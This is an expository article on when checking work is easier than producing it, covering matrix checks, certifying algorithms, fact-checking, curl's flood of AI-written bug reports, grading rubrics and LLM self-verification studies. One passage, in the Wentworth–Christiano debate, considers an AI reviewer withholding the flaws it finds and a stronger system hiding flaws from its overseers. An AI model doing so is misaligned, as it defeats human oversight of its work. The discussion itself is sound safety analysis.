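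*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes a safer way to check matrix products supplied by a language model. The checker chooses a new r for each round and asks the model for Br, A(Br) and Cr, and a program that does exact arithmetic recalculates all three. The model has to commit to C before the checker chooses r. If the model had r first, it could put errors where the check would miss them, such as anywhere in the second column of C when the second number in r is 0.

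### Whether the gap is permanent

Freivalds' check takes about n² steps, and no check can do much better, since just reading the matrices takes about that many. For very large matrices, the gap between checking and multiplying therefore depends on how fast multiplication can be. The schoolbook method takes about n³ steps and Strassen's about n^2.81. The exponent of matrix multiplication is the smallest power of n that methods can get arbitrarily close to. Many researchers expected it to be 2, in which case the gap would almost disappear.

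In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is at most 9/4, and Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, proved the same bound independently. In November OpenAI claimed that the exponent is exactly 9/4, which would mean that no method can bring it down to 2. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, notes that OpenAI reports a machine-checked version of the proof, but found no independent run of the check and no public assessment by a specialist.

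If the claim holds, the gap is permanent and grows at least as fast as n^(1/4), which is slow. For n = 1,000, OpenAI's lower bound is about 2.8 million multiplications, roughly as many as one round of the check. The much larger gap in practice at that size depends on the methods people use to multiply.

The shortcut also seems to need random choices. In *Matrix Multiplication Verification Using Coding Theory*, Bennett, Gajulapalli and colleagues call it a longstanding challenge to remove them while still checking faster than one can multiply. This is possible in special cases, such as when the checker knows in advance that no more than about n of the n² entries can be wrong. An algorithm without random choices can then check the product in close to n² steps. The checker might know this if a trusted computer calculated the product and a noisy connection then damaged a few entries.

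Chen claims to have proved that there is no such shortcut in general. In exact arithmetic on real numbers, the number of steps needed by a checker that makes no random choices and no mistakes would grow with the same exponent as the number needed to multiply. The statements in the two 2025 papers would then hold for checkers that must never be wrong, but not for those that may be wrong once in a million times. Chen invites others to verify the proof and writes that generative AI developed its core, so it is too early to rely on it.

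Some matrix products take about as much work to check as to compute, even if the checker can make random choices. Multiplying an n-by-n matrix by a single column takes n² multiplications, one for each number in the matrix. *Maverick* notes that Freivalds' check takes about as many, so it saves nothing. The same obstacle arises in adding 900-digit numbers, where solving takes little more work than reading the input.

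### Programs whose answers others can check

Freivalds' check works without any knowledge of the program that produced C. Manuel Blum and Sampath Kannan turned this into a general method in *Designing Programs That Check Their Work*, which they presented in 1989. Their *program checker* receives a program, one input and the program's output for that input, and may also run the program on other inputs. It must accept if the program is right on every input, and reject if the output for the given input is wrong. It may fail in either case, with a probability that the user can make as small as they like.

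Blum and Kannan also wanted the checker to do something different from the program, so they required its own work, not counting any runs of the program, to grow more slowly than the work of solving the problem. A checker that solved the problem again would break this rule and might also contain the same mistake as the program. Freivalds' check satisfies the rule as long as multiplying matrices takes more than about n² steps. Checking a program's answer is also easier than proving the program correct for every input, because the checker only has to judge the answer it is given.

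*Certifying Algorithms*, a 2011 survey by Ross McConnell, Kurt Mehlhorn, Stefan Näher and Pascal Schweitzer, describes an approach in which the solver does more of the work. A *certifying algorithm* returns a certificate, which they call a witness, with each answer. One of their examples is deciding whether a graph, a set of points with lines between some of them, is two-colourable. A graph is two-colourable if every point can be coloured red or blue so that each line joins a red point to a blue one.

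Consider the problem of deciding whether the points of a network can be coloured with two colours so that every line joins points of different colours. An ordinary program might answer only "yes" or "no", and a checker would have to solve the problem again to confirm the answer. A certifying program that answers "yes" also returns the colouring, and the checker confirms that the ends of each line have different colours. If the answer is "no", the program returns a loop with an odd number of lines, which can't be coloured because the two colours would have to alternate around it.

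The program can find this loop without much extra work. For example, suppose five points are joined in a ring by the lines 1–2, 2–3, 3–4, 4–5 and 5–1. The program colours point 1 red, its neighbours 2 and 5 blue, and their neighbours 3 and 4 red. But a line joins 3 and 4, so the colouring fails. The routes from 3 and 4 back to point 1, together with the line between 3 and 4, form a loop of five lines. The same method works on any graph that isn't two-colourable. Two points of the same colour are both an even number of steps from the start or both an odd number, so the two routes back have an even number of lines in total, and the line between the points makes the total odd.

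For a "yes" answer, this saves the checker little work, because finding a colouring takes little more work than reading the graph, so R stays near 1. It can save a great deal for a "no" answer. If a graph with a million lines contains a triangle, the checker may need to look up only the triangle's three lines.

McConnell and his colleagues were mainly interested in reliability, which matters even when R is near 1. Mehlhorn and Näher had developed LEDA, a library of programs for problems of this kind. An early version of its test for whether one can draw a graph without crossing lines gave wrong "no" answers. With a certificate, a user can catch such a mistake without understanding the program or trusting its authors. The checker can be much shorter than the program, so it is easier to get right.

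Certificates can also help a little with the shop's sales figures. If the script prints each order it removed as a duplicate, along with the original order, a checker can confirm each removal by comparing the two records. But the list doesn't include duplicates the script missed, and to find those the checker still has to go through all the orders.

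## Tasks that are harder to check than to produce

Anyone can check a sum by adding the numbers again, so checking it takes at most about as much work as the original addition. But writing a second essay on the same topic wouldn't show whether an essay full of doubtful claims was accurate, because a person can write an essay without finding out whether its claims are true.

Solving a task means producing a correct answer, but when people call a task harder to check than to produce, they usually mean that checking takes more work than producing any answer, right or wrong. Checking takes much more work than writing when the author doesn't look anything up. An author who looks up each fact before writing it down has already done much of the checker's work, so writing and checking take similar amounts of work.

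### An essay contains many claims

Fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it. Wei explains this by citing Brandolini's law, the Italian programmer Alberto Brandolini's 2013 remark that refuting bullshit takes an order of magnitude more energy than producing it. The factor of ten is a figure of speech, but a gap that large could easily arise.

Suppose someone writes an essay containing 40 factual statements from memory in an hour. If a checker needs ten minutes to find a reliable source for each statement, the check takes nearly seven hours. The checker has to look outside the essay for evidence, and finding the source for a date rarely helps with the statistic in the next sentence. A Sudoku also has many conditions, but each takes seconds to check because the grid contains everything the checker needs.

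Spot checks save time but can miss errors. If 4 of the 40 statements are false, a checker who looks up five at random will miss all four about 57% of the time. One false statement is enough to show that the essay isn't fully accurate, so rejecting it may take only ten minutes, but accepting it takes all 40 searches.

*bullshit asymmetry principle* (2019), a post on Andrew Gelman's statistics blog, discusses when Brandolini's law is true and suggests a further cause, which is that it is much easier to suggest that something might be true than to demonstrate conclusively that it isn't. Its example is cold fusion, where a single experiment with strange results attracted a lot of attention and other scientists then had to do much more work to discredit it. The law fails for claims that a checker can refute in one step, such as "Sydney is the capital of Australia", which anyone with an atlas can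 reject about as fast as someone else can write it.

### A diet takes years to test

The evidence needed to check an essay usually exists, and the checker has to find it. Nobody has such evidence yet for Wei's diet of only bison and broccoli. To get it, someone has to persuade some people to eat the diet and others not to, then wait to see whether their health differs.

The number of people depends on how large the benefit is. Suppose that 4% of people on their usual diet have a heart attack or stroke within five years, and that the new diet would reduce this to 3%. If researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% level of statistical significance, the number of people they need in each group is roughly

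$$n \approx (1.96+0.84)^2 \times \frac{0.04\times0.96+0.03\times0.97}{(0.04-0.03)^2} \approx 5{,}300$$

Checking a proposal of a few words would therefore take about 10,600 people followed for five years. A larger trial could finish sooner, because a larger group has more heart attacks each year, but it couldn't reveal harms that take twenty years to develop.

In *Primary Prevention of Cardiovascular Disease with a Mediterranean Diet* (2013), Estruch, Ros and colleagues reported fewer heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths among people on Mediterranean diets. Their trial followed 7,447 people in Spain for a median of 4.8 years. The trial itself also needed checking. In 2018, five years after publication, they retracted the paper because some people had not been assigned to diets at random. For example, members of the same household had sometimes received the same diet. They published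 a new analysis with similar results and more cautious conclusions.

### "This code has no security hole"

A claim about all inputs can be hard to check even when checking each one takes almost no time. A program that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible inputs, or about 3.4 × 10^38, and a computer that tried a billion of them per second would need about 10^22 years to finish. A test suite can therefore check only a sample of these inputs. Luu's *Testing v. informal reasoning* quotes the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's well-known remark that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence.

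The opposite claim, "this code has a security hole", can be much easier to confirm. If a login program admits anyone who types a certain 20-letter user name, a person who knows the name can demonstrate the hole in seconds, while anyone else would have to search about 2 × 10^28 possible names or study the code.

Complexity theory makes this difference exact. *A Note on the Hardness of Verifying and Generating Reductions* (2026) considers programs that translate questions of one kind into questions of another. A program is correct if every translated question has the same answer as the original. The paper proves that checking this is co-NP-complete when the program has a time limit and small logic circuits define both kinds of question. Checking is therefore as hard as any problem whose "no" answers have short certificates. Here, one mistranslated question is a short certificate that the program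 is wrong. If NP and co-NP differ, as most researchers believe, some correct programs have no short certificate of correctness.

A checker can still read the code and reason about all inputs at once, as programmers do every day. The result rules out only a method of doing this that is both fast and reliable for every program, and it assumes that P does not equal NP.

### Wentworth's example and Christiano's replies

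In a 2022 post, *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth points out that NP contains, by definition, only problems whose solutions are easy to check. People who know about P and NP often come to believe that checking is generally easier than solving, but he argues that this lesson doesn't carry over to problems outside NP.

His counterexample is writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops instead of running forever. This is trivial, since the program can just print "hello" and stop. But no program can decide for every program whether it halts. Suppose that a program H could. Someone could then write a program D that runs H on D's own code and does the opposite of H's answer, looping forever if the answer is "halts" and stopping if it is "runs forever". H would be wrong about D either way. A checker can run a program,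 which settles the question if the program stops. But if it is still running after a year, that doesn't show whether it will ever stop.

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, objected that the example compares making an easy case with judging the hardest ones, and that the same comparison would make even a pile of sand seem harder to check than to produce. Anyone asked for a pile more than 6 inches tall can make one of 12 inches. Judging a pile of 6.0000001 inches requires very precise instruments and a philosophical decision about what "tall" means. But a customer who receives such a pile can ask for a taller one. Similarly, someone who commissions a program that halts can reject any program that doesn't obviously halt.

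Several other commenters also wanted the producer to do more of the work. One noted that a program without loops or procedures that call themselves always halts, and a checker can see at a glance whether a program has either. Another argued that checking a solution includes checking the reasons for it, so the customer should demand a proof and reject any that is too hard to follow. Similarly, many websites don't let users post HTML, the code that web pages consist of, because it is hard to verify that a piece of HTML is harmless. They offer a simpler format instead.

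One commenter proposed numbers with exactly two prime factors as a better example than halting. Anyone can make one by multiplying two primes. As far as anyone knows, a checker who receives only the product has to factor it, which is enormously more work for a number as long as RSA-250. Here the producer has made a correct candidate, so R is far below 1. But the producer also knows the factors, and if the customer requires them too, the checker only has to multiply them and test that both are prime, which a computer can do in well under a second.

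Wentworth doubted that sending work back would help against an adversary. He thought checking is hard mainly when someone may be looking for inputs that cause mistakes, so the checker has to be right for every input. The customer would only send back programs that look doubtful, so an adversary would submit one that appears to halt but doesn't, and the customer would accept it.

Christiano and Wentworth also disagreed about what everyday experience shows. Christiano had observed that reviewing papers is easier than writing them, and that investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort it took to commit. Wentworth replied that this experience is a biased sample, because people mostly notice and outsource the tasks that are easy to check. He argued that reviewing is easier than writing only because reviewers don't have to find every error. If missing one meant a death sentence,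 he expected almost nobody would feel competent to review. Christiano answered that nobody would be competent to write papers either if *including* an error carried the same penalty. He thought that delegating work to AI requires only a meaningful probability of catching bad work.

Christiano's main argument was that checking can itself be divided into two tasks, finding possible flaws and confirming them. It may be extremely hard to tell whether code has a security problem, but confirming a real one is usually easy once someone has pointed it out. A second AI system could therefore look for flaws in the first system's work, and people would judge only the flaws it reports. The alignment researcher Jan Leike makes the same argument in a talk, *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*. People will struggle to evaluate a whole code base written by a language model, but if another model points out possible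 bugs, they only have to decide whether each one is real.

Christiano asked for counterexamples, meaning software with a flaw that people would struggle to confirm even after someone had explained it. Wentworth replied that such cases could be common without anyone noticing, so the lack of known examples was weak evidence that they were rare. He suggested looking at obfuscated code contests and at jury trials, where jurors hear each lawyer point out flaws in the other's case and still often reach unreliable verdicts. Christiano had looked at entries to the Underhanded C Contest, whose participants hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found the tricks fairly easy to recognise once explained. He added that someone who claims to have found a vulnerability can demonstrate it by attacking the system, so the dispute doesn't have to be settled by argument. Another commenter objected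 that juries may be unreliable for other reasons, such as unclear instructions from the court.

The contest is better evidence than the juries because the truth about each entry is known. But people wrote those entries, and a system much better at programming than its reviewers might hide its flaws in ways that take far more explaining. Neither side had evidence about that. One commenter also pointed out a gap in Christiano's argument. A reviewer who fixes every reported flaw still doesn't know whether others remain. The reports may stop because the code is safe, because the second system can't find the remaining flaws, or because it finds them but withholds them.

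In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth later described the disagreement as his best guess at why the two have such different expectations about AI. If checking is generally easy, people can delegate work they couldn't do themselves, including research on making AI safe. A reader who sided with Christiano replied that Wentworth was arguing against a different claim, since checking can be difficult and still be easier than doing the work. A refrigerator may have faults its buyer will never notice, but this is a reason not to delegate only if the buyer could more easily build a better one.

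### What complexity theory settles

Complexity theory doesn't decide between Wentworth and Christiano, because its results concern different comparisons. Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can decide what a program will eventually do, such as whether it will halt. This rules out a checker that is right about every program, but not one that is right about every program a customer is willing to accept. For example, a customer who accepts only programs without loops has such a checker.

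One commenter under Wentworth's post pointed out that checking the answer to a fixed yes/no question can never be much harder than solving it if the certificate can be chosen freely, because the checker can always run the solver's method. The halting example is consistent with this because the producer chooses the program and needs to find only one that halts, while the checker must handle any program.

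Whether real work resembles the easy cases or the hard ones depends on the work and who produces it. A proof that P ≠ NP wouldn't determine which it resembles, because programmers, whether honest or malicious, don't necessarily produce the hardest inputs.

### Bug reports to curl

Christiano's claim that a flaw is easy to confirm applies to correct reports. An incorrect report can take much longer to judge, because there is no working attack to reproduce. If the reviewer tries to reproduce the attack and fails, they have to find out whether the mistake is in the report or in their attempt. Open-source projects now receive many incorrect reports, because a language model can write one in about a minute.

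The best-documented case is curl, a free program and library for transferring data over the internet. From April 2019 the project paid rewards for reports of security vulnerabilities. Daniel Stenberg, who created curl, described the effect of AI in a July 2025 post, *Death by a thousand slops*. The project was receiving about two reports a week. About 20% were "AI slop", and only about 5% of the year's reports had described real vulnerabilities. Three or four of the security team's seven members usually looked at each report, and each spent half an hour to three hours on it.

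By these figures, a report takes between 1.5 and 12 hours of work in total. If one report in 20 is genuine, the team spends 30 to 240 hours for every real vulnerability. Stenberg said more than 15% of reports were genuine in earlier years, which would mean at most about 10 to 80 hours. One person could read the reports in an afternoon, so most of the burden came from the time needed to refute each false claim. heise online's *curl* describes reports that seem plausible, take a lot of effort to reproduce and then turn out to be nonsense.

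According to LWN, Stenberg first tried other ways to stop the reports. He added a question to the submission form about whether the reporter had used AI, and people admitted it for three or four reports and then stopped. He banned people, but they could open a new account the next day. Public shaming helped somewhat. The project ended the rewards in January 2026. He wrote in the announcement, quoted in LWN's *Stenberg*, that the reports took "a serious mental toll" and sometimes a long time to debunk, and that many reporters argued at length for their finding but rarely helped to improve curl. According to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project's new policy says that rewards give people too strong an incentive to make up problems.

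The reward had made the imbalance worse. A reporter could earn money from a report that took a minute to write, and lost nothing if it was wrong, while the team had to check it. Ending the rewards reduces what people can gain from a false report, but doesn't make the report easier to refute. Google has also paused its reward scheme for open-source software. A headline in ITPro's *curl open source bug bounty program scrapped* attributes the pause to automated submissions, most of them invalid.

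AI has also helped curl. In *curl Removes Bug Bounties*, Tsai cites Stenberg as saying he knows of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that led to corrections. This supports Christiano and Leike's proposal to have AI look for flaws. But the AI must also report few flaws that don't exist, or people will spend their time checking false reports, as curl's security team did.

### Marking schemes do part of the work in advance

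When many people or models will answer the same question, someone can do part of the checking before any answers arrive by writing a marking scheme (many sources say "rubric"), a list of criteria for grading open-ended work. A grader then decides whether an answer meets each criterion, which is a narrower question than whether the answer is good.

Arora, Wei and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI used this approach in *HealthBench*, a test of how well AI models answer questions about health. Wei is the author of the essay on asymmetry of verification. The test has 5,000 conversations, and 262 physicians wrote 48,562 different criteria for them, or about ten per conversation. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for things that an answer shouldn't do. The score for one answer is

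$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{points for all the criteria that the answer meets}}{\text{sum of all the positive points}}$$

In an invented example, a 70-year-old man who takes blood thinners has a headache the day after hitting his head and asks what to take for it.

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Tells him to get emergency care today | 10 |
| Explains that blood thinners raise the risk of bleeding in the brain | 6 |
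| Lists warning signs such as vomiting or confusion | 4 |
| Recommends ibuprofen | −8 |

An answer that sends him to emergency care and explains the risk gets 16 of 20 points, or 0.8. One that sends him there, lists the warning signs and recommends ibuprofen for the journey gets (10 + 4 − 8)/20, or 0.3.

In HealthBench, an AI model, GPT-4.1, reads the conversation and grades the answer on one criterion at a time. Arora and colleagues checked its reliability by comparing its verdicts with those of physicians on 34 criteria that apply to many conversations. They measured agreement with the macro F1 score, which gives equal weight to the verdicts "met" and "not met". Perfect agreement scores 1, and random guessing about 0.5. GPT-4.1 scored 0.71. This isn't very high, but the physicians also disagreed with each other, and the model did better than the average physician in five of the seven subject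 areas.

A better grader can't remove disagreement among experts. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) found that the physician's identity explained only 2.4% of the variation in disagreement, so differences in how strict physicians were explain little of it. Missing context or ambiguous wording more than doubled the odds of disagreement, which suggests that better-written questions would help.

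Agreement can be higher when the criteria concern facts about a piece of work. For *PaperBench* (2025), Starace, Jaffe and colleagues had AI models try to reproduce 20 machine learning papers. They wrote the marking schemes with the papers' authors, dividing each paper into smaller and smaller requirements, such as whether the code implements a certain step, for a total of 8,316. An expert needs tens of hours to grade one attempt. An AI grader did it for about $66 and reached an F1 score of 0.83 against human grading. The schemes took experts days of work per paper, but they can be reused for any number of attempts.

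A marking scheme may not help at all with grading essays. Yeadon and colleagues found that AI models marked physics questions more accurately when given the official solutions, but they saw no such improvement when the models marked 275 physics essays. Without a marking scheme, the models' ranking of the essays had a correlation of about 0.1 with the human markers' ranking, where 1 would mean the same order. With the scheme, the correlation was about 0. A model can look for a stated fact in an essay, but a grader given a criterion like "well argued" must still make almost the same judgement as without it.

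Even a perfect grader can apply only the criteria it has. In the example of the man with the headache, an answer could meet all three positive criteria, avoid ibuprofen, and tell him to drive himself to hospital. It would score 1.0, because nobody had thought of a criterion about driving. The scheme's writers can add one after they see such an answer, but they can't list every kind of bad advice beforehand, so the negative criteria test only for the harms that someone anticipated. HealthBench also scores only what a model writes. Finding out whether people who follow the advice become healthier would take a trial, as it does for a diet.

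## How large the gap is when AI models do both the solving and the checking

A model's HealthBench score is useful even if the grader makes some mistakes, because the score combines thousands of verdicts. A checker that has to pick a few right answers out of many wrong ones needs to be much more accurate.

### Harder tasks need stricter checkers

Suppose an AI model answers a hard question correctly 1% of the time, and a checker passes every right answer and 1% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 answers, the checker passes all 100 right ones and 99 of the 9,900 wrong ones, so about half of the answers it passes are right. If it passed 0.1% of the wrong answers, about 10 would get through, and 91% of the passed answers would be right.

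In general, let a be the solver's accuracy, t the share of right candidates that the checker passes, and f the share of wrong candidates that it passes. The share of accepted candidates that are right is then

$$p = \frac{a\,t}{a\,t + (1-a)\,f}$$

Here are some values of p for checkers that pass every right candidate (t = 1):

| Solver's accuracy | f = 10% | f = 1% | f = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90.9% | 99.0% | 99.9% |
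| 10% | 52.6% | 91.7% | 99.1% |
| 1% | 9.2% | 50.3% | 91.0% |

If the solver's accuracy drops from 10% to 1%, the checker must accept wrong answers about a tenth as often to keep p near 91%. A checker that works well on easy questions can therefore be nearly useless on hard ones, even if it tells right answers from wrong ones equally well on both.

False rejects have a smaller effect on p, but they make more work for both the solver and the checker. If the checker in the bottom right corner of the table rejected half of the right answers, p would fall only from 91% to 83%. But the solver would have to produce about 167 answers for each accepted one, up from 91, and the checker would have to judge them all.

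*Verifier gain* is p − a, the share of accepted candidates that are right minus the solver's accuracy without a checker. In the example, it is about 49 percentage points with 1% false accepts and 90 points with 0.1%. It is zero for a checker that accepts everything or decides by tossing a coin. A checker's accuracy is a much worse guide to how much it helps. When 99% of answers are wrong, a checker that rejects everything is 99% accurate, and one that accepts every right answer and 1% of the wrong ones is only slightly more accurate, at 99.01%.

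*When Does Verification Pay Off?* introduced verifier gain to predict how much better a solver does if it keeps producing answers until the checker accepts one. The prediction can be too high when some questions are harder than others. Suppose a solver always gets one question right and gets another right 1% of the time, and the checker passes every right answer and 1% of the wrong ones. If the solver answers both questions equally often, 50.5% of its answers are right and 99% of the accepted ones are, so the verifier gain is 48.5 points. But nearly all the accepted answers are to the easy question. If the solver keeps answering each question until the checker accepts an answer, it gets the easy one right every time and the hard one right about half the time. Its overall accuracy is then about 75%, an improvement of about 25 points.

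The measure still seems useful for comparing checkers. The researchers paired each of 12 models as solver with each of the 12 as checker, and let the solver make up to ten attempts at each question. Pairs with a higher verifier gain improved more, and the correlation was stronger with ten attempts than with three.

### Tool calls on web research questions

*Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification*, from October 2025, measured the work of both solving and checking. Its main test was BrowseComp, a set of about 1,200 questions that each give several conditions for identifying something obscure. In one, the solver has to name a video game from 1992 using clues about other games in the same series, such as that the fifth was the first with a Chinese dub. The solver has to search the web for a game that fits, while a checker given a title only has to look up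 each clue.

The researchers gave three openly available models a search tool and counted how often they used it to find answers and to check them. The same model did both jobs, with different instructions. GLM-4.5 averaged 75.3 tool calls to find an answer to a BrowseComp question and 18.0 to check one. The table gives the number of calls for each job and the ratio between them. BrowseComp-zh is a Chinese counterpart of BrowseComp, and GAIA is a test for general AI assistants.

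| Model | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-zh | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 75.3 / 18.0 = 4.2 | 48.3 / 9.0 = 5.4 | 17.4 / 10.6 = 1.6 |
| K2 | 27.8 / 11.2 = 2.5 | 38.2 / 6.3 = 6.1 | 6.2 / 5.8 = 1.1 |
| Qwen3-2507 | 32.4 / 11.3 = 2.9 | 18.8 / 9.7 = 1.9 | 9.7 / 7.9 = 1.2 |

Most of the variation comes from searching, which took 6 to 75 calls, while checking took 6 to 18. This would make sense if the number of clues limits how much a checker has to look up, however well hidden the answer is. On a fourth test, xbench-DeepSearch, the models needed 3 to 13 calls to find an answer. The researchers considered checking about as hard as solving on that test, and didn't use a checker.

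They also compared two ways of using extra calls, searching for more answers and checking existing ones, on a random sample of 100 BrowseComp questions. With eight attempts per question, taking GLM-4.5's most common answer gave an accuracy of 35.7%. Increasing the attempts to 32 took about 560 more calls per question and raised accuracy to 40.8%. Having GLM-4.5 check its original eight answers took only about 100 more calls and raised accuracy to 45%. Each check produced a confidence score, and the answer with the highest total score was chosen. K2 started at around 10% and reached 15.2% with 370 more calls for searching, or 18% with 77 more for checking.

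More searching helped so little because the models often found the right answer but didn't choose it. GLM-4.5 was right in 16% of single attempts, but for 67% of the questions, at least one of 32 attempts was right. A majority vote misses the right answer if a wrong one is more common.

With 100 questions, an accuracy near 40% has a standard error of about 5 points. Comparing methods on the same questions removes some of this noise, but the difference between 40.8% and 45% could still be partly luck. The difference in the number of calls is much too large to be luck.

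The ratios in the table aren't quite R, because R includes all the work of getting one *correct* answer, including failed attempts. The comparison of extra calls gives a rough estimate of R. GLM-4.5's 24 additional attempts took about 560 calls, or 23 each, and the eight checks took about 12 each. An attempt therefore took only about twice as many calls as a check. This ratio is lower than those in the table, presumably because the table's figures come from settings that made the model search for longer. But if only 16% of attempts are right, one right answer takes about 146 calls, and R is about 12.

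The work of checking also grows with the number of candidates. For its best result on BrowseComp, 54%, GLM-4.5 made 32 attempts per question and checked each answer four times. Checking an answer once takes about a quarter as much work as finding it, so four checks take about as much work as the attempt itself. At the table's rates, the attempts would take about 2,400 calls per question and the checks about 2,300.

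### Checking one's own answers and those of other models

The best result in the deep-search study came from using one model to solve and another to check. Tongyi DeepResearch, a model built for web research, got 43% of the BrowseComp questions right in a single attempt, compared with 19% for GLM-4.5. But it did poorly as a checker, so the researchers had GLM-4.5 check its answers. When Tongyi DeepResearch made 16 attempts and GLM-4.5 checked them, accuracy rose to 69%.

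*When Does Verification Pay Off?*, a study from New York University, tested such pairings using 37 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and nine tasks ranging from Sudoku to general knowledge. It compared models checking their own answers, those of related models (such as a larger Qwen3 model checking a smaller one), and those of models from other families.

Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from having a model from another family check them. Better solvers didn't gain more from checking themselves. They made fewer mistakes as checkers overall, but they were more likely than weaker solvers to accept their own wrong answers.

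A likely reason is that models tend to repeat their mistakes when checking their own answers. If a model has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it will give that answer and then approve it. To test this, the researchers measured how similar different models' written solutions were. Checkers accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions were more similar to the solver's, both within and across model families.

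Training models to reason widened the difference. It improved the Qwen3 models' solving accuracy by 35.4% on average and made them better at checking other families' answers. But they accepted more of their own wrong answers than before, and gained less from checking themselves. The researchers suggest that these models already check their work while solving. They searched the solutions for phrases such as "let me check" and "wait", and found them in 96% of Qwen3's solutions and 73% of DeepSeek's, but only 1–2% of those by the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. This is weak evidence by itself, because a model can write "wait" without checking anything. If the explanation is right, though, a second check by the same model has little left to find.

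Checking helped most on 3-SAT, Sudoku and two sets of mathematics problems, one from primary school and one from the AIME. It helped less on matrix multiplication and on questions about general or specialist knowledge. The theoretical gap between solving and checking Sudoku and 3-SAT, which the paper points to, can't explain much here because the puzzles were tiny. The Sudokus had only 12 empty cells. A solver can usually fill such a cell by looking at the 20 others in its row, column and box, which takes about 240 readings in all, while checking the finished grid takes 243. The 3-SAT puzzles had between two and eight rules. If each rule mentions three different switches, a random setting of the switches obeys five rules about half the time. Solving these puzzles takes hardly more work than checking them, so the models must have gained for some other reason. Perhaps a model that makes a slip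 when filling in a grid is unlikely to make the same slip when reading it.

Checking by other models tended to help more on tasks that models solved more often. This fits the arithmetic above, because most candidates on hard tasks are wrong, so a checker has to be stricter to achieve the same gain. These checkers apparently weren't strict enough.

### Steps in olympiad proofs

Checking is harder when the answer is a proof, because a single wrong step can invalidate it. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected proofs that three leading models of the time (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4) had written for 80 recent mathematics competition problems. Human experts judged all 1,860 steps in 200 proofs. A step counted as right only if it was correct and properly justified and didn't depend on an earlier mistake. By this standard, 58% of the steps were right.

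The experts worked for more than 500 hours, or at least two and a half hours per proof, including several rounds of review. Gemini 2.5 Pro took at most about 15 minutes to write a proof. Human checkers will therefore take much longer to check such proofs than the model takes to write them.

Pandit and colleagues also asked whether checking was easier than solving for the models. Each model judged the steps of its own proofs. For nearly all proofs, the share of steps that the model judged accurately was higher than the share it had got right. The researchers concluded that checking a solution tends to be easier than producing it.

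A checker that accepts every step would score exactly the solve rate. If six of a proof's ten steps are right, a model that approves all ten judges six correctly without checking anything. Only accuracy above the solve rate is evidence that a model can check proofs.

A checker can score far above the solve rate by finding a single error. Suppose a ten-step proof goes wrong at step 4 and all later steps depend on that step. Only the first three steps are right, so the solve rate is 30%. A checker that accepts the first three steps, finds the mistake in step 4 and rejects everything after it judges all ten steps correctly, so it scores 70 points above the solve rate.

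Many models accept nearly everything. The scores in *Hard2Verify* imply that Llama-3.3-70B accepted 98% of the right steps but rejected only 10% of the wrong ones. It judged about 61% of all steps correctly, just 3 points more than if it had accepted everything. Claude Sonnet 4 accepted about 97% of the right steps and rejected 44% of the wrong ones, judging 75% of all steps correctly.

A fairer measure is *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of correct steps a checker accepts and the share of wrong steps it rejects. A checker that accepts everything scores 50%. Llama-3.3-70B scored 54%, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 71%, and GPT-5 scored 87%. So the strongest models could check proofs much better than chance. But these scores cover the proofs of all three models, so they don't show how much easier it is for a model to check its own proof than to write it.

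The results also complicate the advice to use a different model as the checker. GPT-5 rejected a smaller share of the wrong steps in Gemini 2.5 Pro's proofs than in its own. All three models caught Claude Sonnet 4's mistakes most easily. A checker's success therefore depends on how subtle the solver's mistakes are, as well as on how similar the two models are.

For judging steps, more computation helped only when the checker used it to think for longer. The model gpt-oss-120B has adjustable reasoning effort, and its score (a stricter average of the same two shares) rose from 61 at the lowest setting to 75 at the highest. But the smaller gpt-oss-20B did no better when up to 16 of its quick judgements were combined by majority vote. Voting removes random mistakes, but not a mistake that the model makes nearly every time. In the deep-search study, by contrast, repeated checks raised K2's accuracy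 on the Chinese test from 31% to 36%, because the confidence score for an answer varied from one check to the next.

### Facts that models can recognise but not recall

People often recognise a name that they couldn't have recalled. Studies of language models disagree about whether the same is true of them.

*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, December 2024) found that models gained almost nothing from checking their own answers to factual questions. It measured the generation-verification gap, which is how much a model's accuracy rises when it scores its own answers and keeps only those with high scores. On 3,610 questions from the Natural Questions collection, the largest Qwen-2 model gave the right answer 41% of the time, and filtering its answers added less than one percentage point. The smaller models gained no more. Song and colleagues had expected this because a model that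 never learned a fact can neither state nor confirm it.

The Sudoku test showed, less expectedly, that a task can be easy to check in theory but too hard for a particular checker. The puzzles had only four rows and four columns, so checking one means reading each of its 16 cells three times, for its row, column and box. Yet when the Qwen-2 models checked their own grids, the largest model's accuracy rose from 9% to 26%, while the smaller models' accuracy barely changed.

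Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found a gap for factual knowledge, but usually only during one phase of learning. They invented 150 facts, such as "the drug Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease", and trained eight models on ten differently worded sentences about each fact. After every round of training, they asked the models to name the cure, and also to judge a right and a wrong suggestion. The models learned to judge suggestions before they could name the cure, and for a while some judged well above chance but could hardly ever produce the answer. The gap usually closed with further training, although one of the smaller models kept it throughout.

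The gap could also open again. When the researchers went on to train the models on unrelated facts, the models' ability to produce the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to recognise them declined more slowly. When the researchers replaced a fact with a new version, the models gave the new answer but wrongly accepted the old one too, because the new training sentences didn't mark it as wrong.

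Davidson and colleagues argue that the earlier study found no gap because the models had seen the facts in Natural Questions often enough to close it. This explanation is only partly convincing, because even the largest model answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. It may have known some facts well and others not at all, which would also leave no gap.

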